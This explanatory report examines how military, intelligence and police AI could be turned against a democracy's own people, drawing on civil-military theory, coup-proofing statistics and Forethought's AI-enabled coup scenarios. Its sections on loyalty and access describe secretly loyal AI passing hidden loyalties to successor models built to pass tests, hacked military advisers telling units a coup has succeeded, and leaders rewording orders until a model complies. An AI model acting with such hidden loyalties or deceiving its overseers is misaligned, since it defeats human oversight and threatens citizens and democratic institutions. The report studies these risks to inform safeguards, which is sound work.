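# Preventing democracies from turning security AI on their own people

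## How security AI can be turned on a country's own people

Security agencies (military, intelligence, border and police bodies with powers to use force or conduct secret surveillance) are acquiring artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort surveillance data, find targets and advise commanders. Democratic governments usually justify these purchases by citing foreign enemies and serious crime, but the same systems would also work against demonstrators, journalists, judges or members of parliament.

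Democracies have laws, courts and customs that restrain their security agencies from targeting their own people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that AI could bypass these safeguards because it takes so few people to operate. He added that some of the safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. Amodei has a stake in the argument because he heads Anthropic, an AI company that has quarrelled with the American government over limits on military use. Civil liberties lawyers and independent researchers have raised much the same concern on other grounds.

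Inward use means using a military, intelligence or police capability against a country's own population, politicians or institutions, beyond what law and democratic consent allow. The last condition matters most because it excludes permitted domestic work, such as a detective searching a suspect's phone with a warrant or an army unit filling sandbags during a flood.

An agency can lawfully do things that no legislature agreed to, so legality alone does not determine what counts as inward use. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains that American agencies apply the ruling only to records they compel a company to produce, and that they buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Pentagon does not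 count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance. They are a borderline case of inward use because they are lawful by the agencies' own reading but consent to them is doubtful. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to forbid many such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill.

American surveillance law gives its main protections to the "US person", chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident. Students on visas and asylum seekers have weaker protection, but they are also part of the population that an agency could use security AI against.

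### Who gives the order

Political scientists describe the control of armies in terms of a principal, who gives orders, and an agent, who carries them out. Agency theory is the study of how principals get agents to follow orders. In a democracy, the voters are the principal of the elected government, which is in turn the principal of its security agencies. The use of security AI against a country's own people can begin at several points along this chain.

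An agency may act on its own, widening its mission or using its powers in ways that ministers and legislators know little about. During the Vietnam War the US Army, which exists to fight foreign enemies, ran a programme called CONUS Intel that monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. It had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Few real cases involve an agency acting entirely on its own, and investigators usually have to work out how much civilian leaders knew or had asked for.

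An elected leader may instead use an obedient agency, in which case the fault lies in the leader's order. Much of this can happen without any dramatic break. The research organisation Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader do so against chosen opponents. The extreme case is a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes unlawful power. In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other members of the elite seize power by force or the threat of it. Forethought puts the number of successful ordinary coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200.

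A faction may also seize control of the systems against the wishes of the government and most of the agency. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a handful of officers with access to the best hacking tools break into an AI adviser on which most of the military relies. They make it tell every unit that a coup has broad support and is already over. Real plotters often win by making success look inevitable, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. The faction could also be civilian, and Forethought worries at least as much about executives of AI companies as about officers. It traces the danger to AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

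These cases call for different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. A military AI system that obeys the lawful chain of command without question gives some protection against a rogue unit or faction, but it also gives a president who wants to become a dictator the obedient force he needs. A system that can refuse the president protects better against a self-coup, though it gives considerable power to whoever decides when it refuses.

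### What AI changes

Governments have long been able to collect far more information than they could read, but AI could make analyzing it affordable. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimated the cost of having an AI model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumed 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units of data that models process and suppliers bill for) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The total is a little over $300 per camera per year, or about $30 billion for the whole country, which a rich state could afford. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, and a cheap model would make many mistakes.

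Older tools linked records that shared an identifier, such as a name or telephone number, but language models can work from the content and style of raw text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that publicly available models, used through standard interfaces, can link large numbers of pseudonymous accounts to real people. An analyst can also ask a model to find everyone with a particular trait. Just Security gives the example of asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against the immigration police. The answers may well be wrong. One study cited by Just Security found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20 and 60 percent. Even so, a government can use an inaccurate list to frighten its critics.

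The second change is that carrying out an order takes fewer people. The US military's Maven Smart System gathers intelligence feeds on one screen, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon to send. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an assessment of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. It found that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. (Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the corps adopted the software.) Exercises are less demanding than war, and the comparison covers only the staff who choose and process targets, not the crews who fly and fire.

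Even so, a hundredfold cut in staff matters when the AI is used against a country's own citizens, because each of those 2,000 people could have objected, stalled or talked to a journalist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats such refusal and foot-dragging as one of the main checks on government, and mentions the South Korean commanders who refused orders in the 2024 crisis. Amodei likewise warns of too few "fingers on the button".

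AI also lets security forces act faster. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Both Maven figures come from foreign or simulated war, so they don't forecast arrests in an American city, but they suggest how far security forces using AI could outpace institutions that work in days or months. A court can order the release of people whom the police detained yesterday, but it can do much less once a small group has occupied the parliament, cut off its opponents' communications and persuaded the rest of the army that the outcome is settled.

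### The safeguards

The oldest protection is the legal firewall, a rule that keeps a capability, agency or body of data meant for foreign threats from being used domestically, so an official who wants to use it at home has to break the law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists American examples, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for domestic law enforcement, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Foreign and domestic uses are hard to separate in practice. Foreign intelligence programmes also collect Americans' messages without a warrant, and Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans in these programmes.

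Oversight bodies such as courts, parliamentary committees, inspectors and auditors let people outside the chain of command find out what an agency is doing and object. Oversight can require the agency to get approval before it acts, or review its actions afterwards. The speed of AI makes both less effective, especially later review, because by then the harm may be hard to reverse.

Division of capabilities means that no single person or agency holds enough power to act alone. Scholars of the military treat it as part of coup-proofing, which means organizing security forces so that no one can easily use them to seize power. The best-known form of coup-proofing is counterbalancing, which sets separately commanded armed forces against one another. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI systems pass through several officials, and that armies develop these systems with AI from more than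 one supplier, so that a hidden flaw or hidden loyalty in one company's AI cannot spread through the whole force.

Supplier limits are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a company's product. They work only while the customer accepts them. The Pentagon has pressed instead for an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets a government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits, and moved to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 when the company refused. Such a clause adds no protection beyond the law itself, so if a legislature or a government lawyer loosens the law, the contract permits more too. A supplier may also be unable to tell whether the customer is following its limits because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data.

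Developers build model-level restrictions into the AI itself, either by training a model to decline some requests or by adding software around it that blocks them. The most ambitious version is law-following AI, an agent designed to refuse to follow unlawful orders or use unlawful means, even when its user wants it to. It would take over part of the role of soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. Amodei would also give courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, which would combine model-level restrictions with oversight.

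Misuse is hard to detect because a model is often shown only a small piece of what its user is doing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* suggests that the kind of search it describes will be hard to block, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI system has carried out a coup in a democracy, so the case for worry, and for any particular safeguard, rests on analogy with human forces, records of past abuses, and tests. In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI was still too limited to give much help to anyone attempting a coup. Models have improved much since then, so that judgment is dated. But most of Forethought's scenarios for coups by military AI also require a state army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. The exception is a scenario in which a leader or company executive uses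 AI to build a private force quickly and in secret.

Secrecy further limits what is publicly known. According to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, British intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely out of public view, and the government exempts them from many of the rules it does make. Public information is not much better where disclosure is compulsory. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the Trump administration's own minimal standards.

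Each kind of evidence answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of civilian control | Why armed forces that could seize power usually obey | They assume agents with careers, friends and doubts |
| Statistics on coups | Which ways of organising forces go with fewer or less successful attempts | All the forces are human, and mature democracies supply few cases |
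| Case studies of refusal | How soldiers and officials came to say no, and what that prevented | An AI system may have no equivalent motive |
| Official inquiries | What agencies did in secret, often from their own files | They come late, and only after someone has raised the alarm |
| Court and audit records | How agencies break rules that already bind them | Breaches that nobody noticed leave no trace |
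| Deployed systems | What agencies already do with AI at home | Public documentation is patchy |
| Contracts | Which limits a supplier can obtain and keep | Terms reveal little about actual use |
| Laws and bills | Which uses legislators forbid or exempt | A bill binds nobody until it passes |
| Tests of AI models | Whether a model declines an improper request under known conditions | An agency may run a different version |

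Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform, and followed each from first idea to current state. They found the same features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences between types of regime. They also found that systems under security and military bodies often escape formal oversight. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". The study covered only systems with enough public documentation in English, which excluded the most secret ones, and six cases cannot show how common these patterns are.

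Researchers can test models for misuse before anything goes wrong and repeat the tests when a new model appears. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a small exploratory study, put surveillance requests to a chatbot and reported high-risk behaviour. Such a result applies to a commercial product on the day of the test. It may not apply to the model that an intelligence service runs on a classified network, which may have different training, different instructions and no outside testers.

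## Theories of civilian control and forces that always obey

A country needs armed forces strong enough to do anything its government asks, and obedient enough to do only what the government authorises. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) wrote that the main theories of civilian control try to reconcile these two needs. Most of that work treats disobedience as the danger. If AI gives a government forces that never disobey, the danger comes instead from the person giving the orders.

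### Professional soldiers and supervised soldiers

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) shaped the debate by distinguishing two forms of civilian control. Under objective control, civilians decide when and why to fight but let officers run operations, and in return officers stay out of politics and obey. Under subjective control, civilians pull the armed forces into politics and meddle in military matters, which Huntington thought made an army less neutral and worse at fighting.

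Huntington's idea of military obedience was very broad. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, quotes his view that a professional officer corps will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". That excludes a usurper, but not obviously an elected president who has started to dismantle the courts, since he came to office lawfully.

In her 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, the political scientist Brooks writes that American officers still learn Huntington's norms from the start of their careers. She objects that Huntington wanted officers to keep politics out of their thinking as well as their conduct. Commanders who follow him, she argues, have no good response when a president presents the military as his political ally, as she says Donald Trump often did. An officer used to ignoring politics may also be slow to notice that an order is partisan.

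Huntington's predictions have not held up well either. He expected a serious foreign threat to strain relations between soldiers and a liberal society, so the end of the Cold War should have eased that strain. In *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) point out that conflicts between American generals and civilians became more frequent after the Cold War ended.

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, offered a different account, based on agency theory. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military. The military chooses whether to "work" (do what civilians want) or "shirk" (pursue its own preferences), depending on whether it expects civilians to catch and punish it. Shirking usually takes forms short of open mutiny, such as delaying an order, leaking a plan to the press, or exaggerating the troops and casualties an operation would require. Civilians can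 investigate and hold hearings, or rely on journalists and think tanks to report problems. They can punish shirking by dismissing officers, cutting budgets or taking decisions away from the military. Close monitoring takes time and money, and it can interfere with the operation.

Sulmasy and Yoo take from Feaver a condition for obedience. The military obeys when

*chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of the punishment > gain from shirking.*

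Suppose a general prefers his own plan to the president's, and following it would gain him 10 arbitrary units. He has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and, if caught, a 60 percent chance of being punished, which would mean a loss of 40 units. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he obeys. If the president becomes too weak to sack popular generals and the chance of punishment drops to 40 percent, the expected penalty falls to 8, and the general shirks by following his own plan.

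According to Owens, Feaver reads American history in much this way. When Harry Truman, an unpopular president, fired Douglas MacArthur, a popular war hero, officers learned to expect punishment, and the lesson lasted for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s civilians monitored closely, but Bill Clinton's poor standing with the military made punishment unlikely, and shirking increased.

### When obedience becomes the danger

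The condition for obedience does not depend on whether the order is lawful. Suppose the president tells the same general to arrest the leaders of the opposition. The general now has more reasons to refuse, including his conscience, the risk of prosecution under a later government and the opinion of his fellow officers. If those reasons raise his gain from shirking to 30, an expected penalty of 12 will not make him obey. The president would have to raise both the chance of detection and the chance of punishment to 90 percent to get an expected penalty of 32.4. That would take many informers and loyal prosecutors, and people would notice him recruiting them.

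In agency theory, an autonomous weapon with no aims of its own is the perfect agent, because it gains nothing from shirking and carries out any order without being watched or threatened. The same obedience would make it very useful in a self-coup.

Even among humans, shirking can be hard to tell apart from a legitimate objection. One of Sulmasy and Yoo's main examples of friction is military lawyers' opposition to the special commissions that George W. Bush set up to try terrorism suspects. Yoo was not a neutral observer, since he had worked as a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions. If the military lawyers had been perfectly obedient, the administration would have avoided a dispute with them but would not have heard a warning that proved correct.

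MacArthur's case shows why a right to refuse is dangerous if the person refusing decides alone how far it extends. After his dismissal he told the Massachusetts legislature that soldiers owe their loyalty to the country and its Constitution, and not to whoever "temporarily" holds executive power. A general who refused to close down Congress could say the same, but MacArthur was defending his campaign for a wider war that the elected president had rejected. Human law has not settled how far a right to refuse extends. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that could violate civil liberties. Anyone who designs a military AI system that can refuse orders will have to specify the limits of that right.

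### What rulers have to give their guards

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The usual conclusion is that a ruler facing a serious enemy must build a strong army and accept a higher risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning omits the fact that a general who seizes power then has to face the enemy himself.

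In their model, one side's chance of winning a fight is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides (leaving aside differences in competence). Suppose the army has strength 3 and the ruler's own defences have strength 1, so a coup succeeds 75 percent of the time. The general values ruling the country at 1 and his present position at 0.4, and attempting a coup reduces his expected value by 0.1. Against a foreign enemy of strength 1, the army also wins 75 percent of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to him and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.46, so he attempts the coup. Against an enemy of strength 12, the army wins only 20 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.08 to him and a coup 0.05, so he stays loyal.

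McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a known threat tends to keep armies loyal, and that the risk of disloyalty comes from uncertainty about how serious the threat is. A ruler who overestimates the enemy may pay for a large army whose generals know the enemy is weak.

In the model, a general chooses whether to be loyal based on his incentives. Rulers encourage loyalty by recruiting from groups that already do well under the regime, or by making a coup harder. AI could change this because a developer might be able to train loyalty into a system as a fixed trait. A ruler could then escape the dilemma by having a strong guard that would not try to seize power. That would leave citizens at risk from the ruler, who would himself be at risk from whoever trained the guard.

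A ruler who needs soldiers to repress his own people has a similar problem. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, notes that police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, but lack the people and equipment to put down tens of thousands of protesters. The dictator needs the army for that, and soldiers can also use against him whatever he gives them to suppress the opposition.

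Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant may drive his subjects like animals but must lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept his army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When the protests that began in 2010 overwhelmed his police, the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help them, and Ben Ali fled the country. Egypt's army, which had a privileged position and ran its own businesses, also refused to crush the uprising in its country, and then tried to secure control over its own budget under the new constitution.

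Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) uses a game-theoretic model and data on many countries to argue that military intervention in a dictatorship is most likely when the threat of mass unrest is moderate. If the threat is small, the dictator can manage without the army. If it is extreme, he has to give the army whatever it asks for. In between, each side bargains by testing how far the other will go, and sometimes one of them misjudges this and the army intervenes.

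In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2019) extend the argument from armies to the specialised security agencies that stop opponents from organising. These agencies, too, can use their position to gain influence over the ruler. Much of their work is watching people and sorting information, which AI systems can already do in part, so a ruler could start to depend less on them well before anyone builds a robot army.

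These studies concern dictators, whereas an elected leader also faces courts and voters. But an elected leader who turned to large-scale repression would need the same kinds of people, and they could refuse or demand something in return. Automation would weaken that protection but not remove it at once, since technicians and suppliers would still have to keep the machines running.

### A hundred people or a hundred copies

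If a single refusal can stop an unlawful order, the order is more likely to fail when the members of a force decide separately whether to obey. Suppose the order needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the work, again with a 5 percent chance of refusal. Because the copies share one disposition, either all of them refuse or none do, so the order goes through 95 percent of the time. If three independent models each have to cooperate, the order goes through 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of the time. The average willingness to refuse is the same in all three cases.

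The figure for people depends heavily on assumptions that real leaders work hard to undermine. Leaders can frighten people or replace those who refuse, and people are influenced by those around them.

| Case | Calculation | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who decide independently; one refusal stops the order | 0.95^100 | 0.6% |
| Fear cuts each person's chance of refusing to 1% | 0.99^100 | 37% |
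| People copy one another and act as ten blocs of ten | 0.95^10 | 60% |
| The leader can replace each refuser once | (1 − 0.05²)^100 | 78% |
| The order needs only 90 of the 100 | chance of ten or fewer refusals | 99% |
| 100 copies of one model | 0.95 | 95% |
| Three independent models, all of which must cooperate | 0.95^3 | 86% |
| Three independent models, any one of which is enough | 1 − 0.05^3 | over 99.9% |

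A leader who can do without a tenth of his people is slightly more likely to get an order carried out by them than by the single model. Human refusal is a strong check only when the order needs nearly everyone and the leader has no time to find substitutes. Officers copying one another can also work against him, because one open refusal may encourage the next. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a few well-known cases, such as the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024, are not enough to estimate a real one.

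The figures for AI also rest on weak assumptions. A leader could try an order on one copy in private, reword it each time the model refuses, and give the real order once he finds a version that works. That would push the 95 percent towards 100. He could not rehearse a coup this way with human officers, because they would remember the question and might report it. But the hope behind law-following AI is that developers could build a model that refused such orders 95 percent of the time. Every copy would then refuse together, and nobody would have to depend on a brave minority.

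Adding suppliers gives limited protection. It would take 14 fully independent models, each with a veto, to bring the leader's chance of success below one half, and models trained on similar data by similar methods will not be fully independent. If the leader can choose whichever of the three models agrees, variety makes his task easier.

### Loyalty and access

Forethought's 2025 report on coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AI could free a plotter from needing other people. They describe three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. All three require AI that beats top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

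An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly puts the instructions of one person or a small group first. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

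In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Davidson describes how a president might argue for such a system. The president could say that drones have never checked whether an order was legal before carrying it out, and that the president is commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would defeat the purpose of the American Constitution, but he is not confident that its text rules out an army of robots loyal to the president.

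Loyal AI could also help a new ruler stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace the people who would not cooperate.

A secretly loyal system appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the head of an AI company who has replaced much of his staff with obedient AI. In their scenario, he orders those systems to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and that model passes the loyalty on when it helps to build its successor. Years later, its successors may be designing or running military equipment, and they would be built to pass the army's tests. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors considered the deception that researchers had trained into models basic and easy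 to discover. They feared that auditors would miss a hidden loyalty if they had weaker AI than the company or saw too little of the training data, though they did not assume that concealment would always succeed.

Exclusive access to the most powerful systems could arise in several ways. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government could merge the remaining ones into a single national project. Within a project, managers might withhold dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff but keep their own access. Once AI could do the research, they might not need human researchers. A leader in that position could ask the AI how to get systems loyal to them into the army, so exclusive access makes the other two risks worse.

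Davidson thinks open loyalty would be enough for a president, who already has the authority to demand it. Secret loyalty is more useful to a company executive, who has no such authority over the army.

A coup also would not require every AI system to be loyal to the plotter. Filan objected that a third of an army should lose to the other two thirds. Davidson replied by citing Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters gain by making success look inevitable. By the same reasoning, Davidson said, a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. AI systems that only refuse to take part may therefore fail to prevent a coup.

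### Objections to the coup scenarios

The history of democratic decline suggests that the threat to fear is elected leaders dismantling checks on their power, not a robot coup. Mature democracies have rarely suffered military coups, and most successful coups since 1950 took place in countries without robust democratic institutions. In Venezuela, and in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, elected leaders weakened courts and other checks step by step, often by changing the law. Davidson accepts this history, and told the AXRP podcast that executive takeovers look like the more realistic danger even without considering AI.

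He replies that AI would help with legal erosion too. A leader who does this today needs many supporters and officials, and has to give them a plausible justification. The leader could do without some of them if AI systems did their work, and Forethought is especially concerned about bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to check the executive. Force could matter later, when the president ignores a court ruling and wants protesters cleared from the streets. This argument is convincing, but it shifts attention from armies to civil servants and police. For example, a rule that no single person may command all of a country's military robots would not have protected Hungary's courts.

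Filan also asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors largely agree that others with access to it would, because groups with similar capabilities could keep one another in check. Their scenarios depend on a wide and lasting gap in AI capabilities. They noted in 2025 that three rival companies had taken turns leading one demanding science test, which falls short of a monopoly. They recommend sharing the strongest systems with legislators and auditors when public release would be too dangerous.

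Arms manufacturers offer another reason for doubt. They have built the weapons of powerful armies for generations, yet neither Filan nor Davidson could think of a manufacturer that had used its weapons to seize power. In Davidson's view, a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and other companies to conspire with it. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and the dominance of a single AI developer would remove the need for a conspiracy. Neither condition holds yet, so a company seizing power is much more speculative than a president misusing powers he already has.

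A leader planning a coup might also hesitate to trust his life to machines that nobody fully understands. Davidson answers that the leader only has to believe they are loyal. If the leader is wrong, the coup may still succeed, and he may lose control to the machines afterwards. Better methods for making AI do what its user wants would not prevent such a coup, and could encourage it by giving the leader better reason to trust the machines.

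Finally, a leader strong enough to put loyal AI into the army may be strong enough to remove any safeguard against it. Davidson and his co-authors concede that many of their proposals could be removed this way, but they answer that a president cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect many would-be autocrats to be opportunists, who would use a loyal force if they already had one but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it.

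## Cross-national studies of coup-proofing

Political scientists have compared how well coup-proofing worked across dozens of countries. Their findings are relevant here because some proposals for dividing control of military AI follow the same logic, although most of the rulers studied were dictators trying to protect themselves.

### Methods and manpower

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office in 1999 despite military defeats.

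Quinlivan found five methods common to the three countries. Rulers gave the posts from which someone could launch a coup to relatives or members of their own ethnic or religious group, while opening the rest of the regime to others. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army. They ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported to the ruler through separate channels. They also encouraged expertise in the regular army and funded the other four methods.

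A ruler who trusts only his own group to staff the security forces runs short of recruits. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 percent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order by force in a conflict like Northern Ireland's may take as many as 20. The Alawites could have policed Syria in quiet times, but a large revolt would have strained their numbers.

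Saddam's own tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was only about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. By the same arithmetic, it could supply one man of that age for every 7,200 Iraqis, so he had to rely on people outside it. If machines could do police work, each of these men would have to control about 14 machines, each equal to one officer, to match the American ratio, and about 144 to match the Northern Irish one. Nobody has such machines yet, but if someone builds them, a very small group could hold down a country without recruiting anyone it distrusts.

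Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how often the same methods failed. Measuring that rate requires data on many countries, including those where rulers fell.

### Whether coup-proofing prevents coups

To judge a precaution, researchers need to estimate how likely a coup would have been without it. In a 2003 article, Belkin and Schofer built an index of coup risk from the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and the country's history of coups. They kept the index separate from the events that set off a particular coup and from the ruler's precautions. It predicted coups better than earlier models. A published copy of their data, *bscoup*, has 5,463 country-year observations and records which had a successful coup.

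Belkin and Schofer also point out that coups can be rare in high-risk countries as well as in low-risk ones. A country may go decades without a coup because no officer wants one, or because those who do have had no opportunity. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly found that coups became less frequent but the general risk to rulers stayed high, even when they held power for a long time. If a ruler had a 3 percent chance of falling to a coup each year, the chance over 20 years would be 46 percent.

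The political scientist Erica De Bruin has done the most detailed work on counterbalancing, the use of rival armed forces. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs and press reports to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She noted who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed, so she could identify the forces that could really have opposed the army.

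De Bruin first published her main result, that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). One possible explanation is that separate forces make a coup harder to organise, since their commanders rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Another is that members of the counterbalancing force resist because they expect the new rulers to disband or demote them. In sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, she found much more evidence for the second explanation. She also checked whether weak armies could explain the pattern, and found that military strength had little to do with either counterbalancing or coup success.

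Counterbalancing did not make attempts less common. In the year after a ruler created a new force, the risk of an attempt went up, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, which reviews De Bruin's 2020 book. Officers may resent a rival that takes money and status from them. The overall effect on a ruler's safety then depends on which change is larger. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical record. The ruler has a 2 percent chance of losing power. If a new force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, he is still worse off once the chance of an attempt rises above 6.7 percent. (The 4 and 30 percent are made up.)

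De Bruin acknowledges that cause and effect could run the other way, because rulers who already expect a coup may be the ones who create new forces. Sudduth's *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017) offers some evidence against this. It found that rulers do less coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, because a dangerous army can threaten a coup if anyone tries to weaken it. If that is right, rulers mostly create new forces when they are fairly safe, and the extra coup attempts afterwards are harder to attribute to a risk that already existed. But it also means that counterbalancing may protect rulers less than it appears to, since those who manage it were safer to begin with.

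The type of force seems to matter too. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's four case studies fit this pattern only in part and are too few to settle the matter. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, and Mali's ruler created a militia and fell, but Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana fell after creating a presidential guard.

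Other researchers have found different results, partly because they measure different things. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015), Böhmelt and Pilster looked at how countries divided their armed forces between rival organisations. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) tested the number of ground combat organisations and the presence of paramilitary forces. Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024) compares these results with De Bruin's.

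| Study | Form of counterbalancing | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on coup success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Security forces outside military command | No reduction; more attempts in the year after a new force appears | Fewer attempts succeed |
| Böhmelt and Pilster, 1975–1999 | Division of the military into rival organisations | Fewer attempts up to about two equally strong organisations, then more | No clear support for the same pattern |
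| Powell | Number of ground combat organisations | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer attempts | Fewer attempts succeed |

A force outside the army's command looks more useful than many armies. Beyond that, the studies' findings conflict, and counterbalancing has a minor influence compared with a country's general condition. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million variations of their model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. One of these researchers later reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, and wrote that his own results had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

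### What coup-proofing costs

A coup can turn into a war when a second armed force resists it. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so where an armed counterweight exists. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 coup escalated into civil war.

Dividing an army also makes it worse at fighting. Quinlivan wrote that Iraq and Syria had such politicised forces that neither could use its full military strength. Pilster and Böhmelt argued in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) that coup-proofing harms battlefield performance more generally, and Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion about authoritarian armies in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Officers who cannot safely talk to other units can plan neither a coup nor a combined attack with them. Saddam's regime fell to an American-led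 invasion in 2003, and the Asad family's fell to rebels in 2024.

Armies buy AI largely because it combines information from many sources and speeds up decisions. Dividing it into separate systems that cannot share data would lose some of that advantage, so commanders would have a serious military argument against it.

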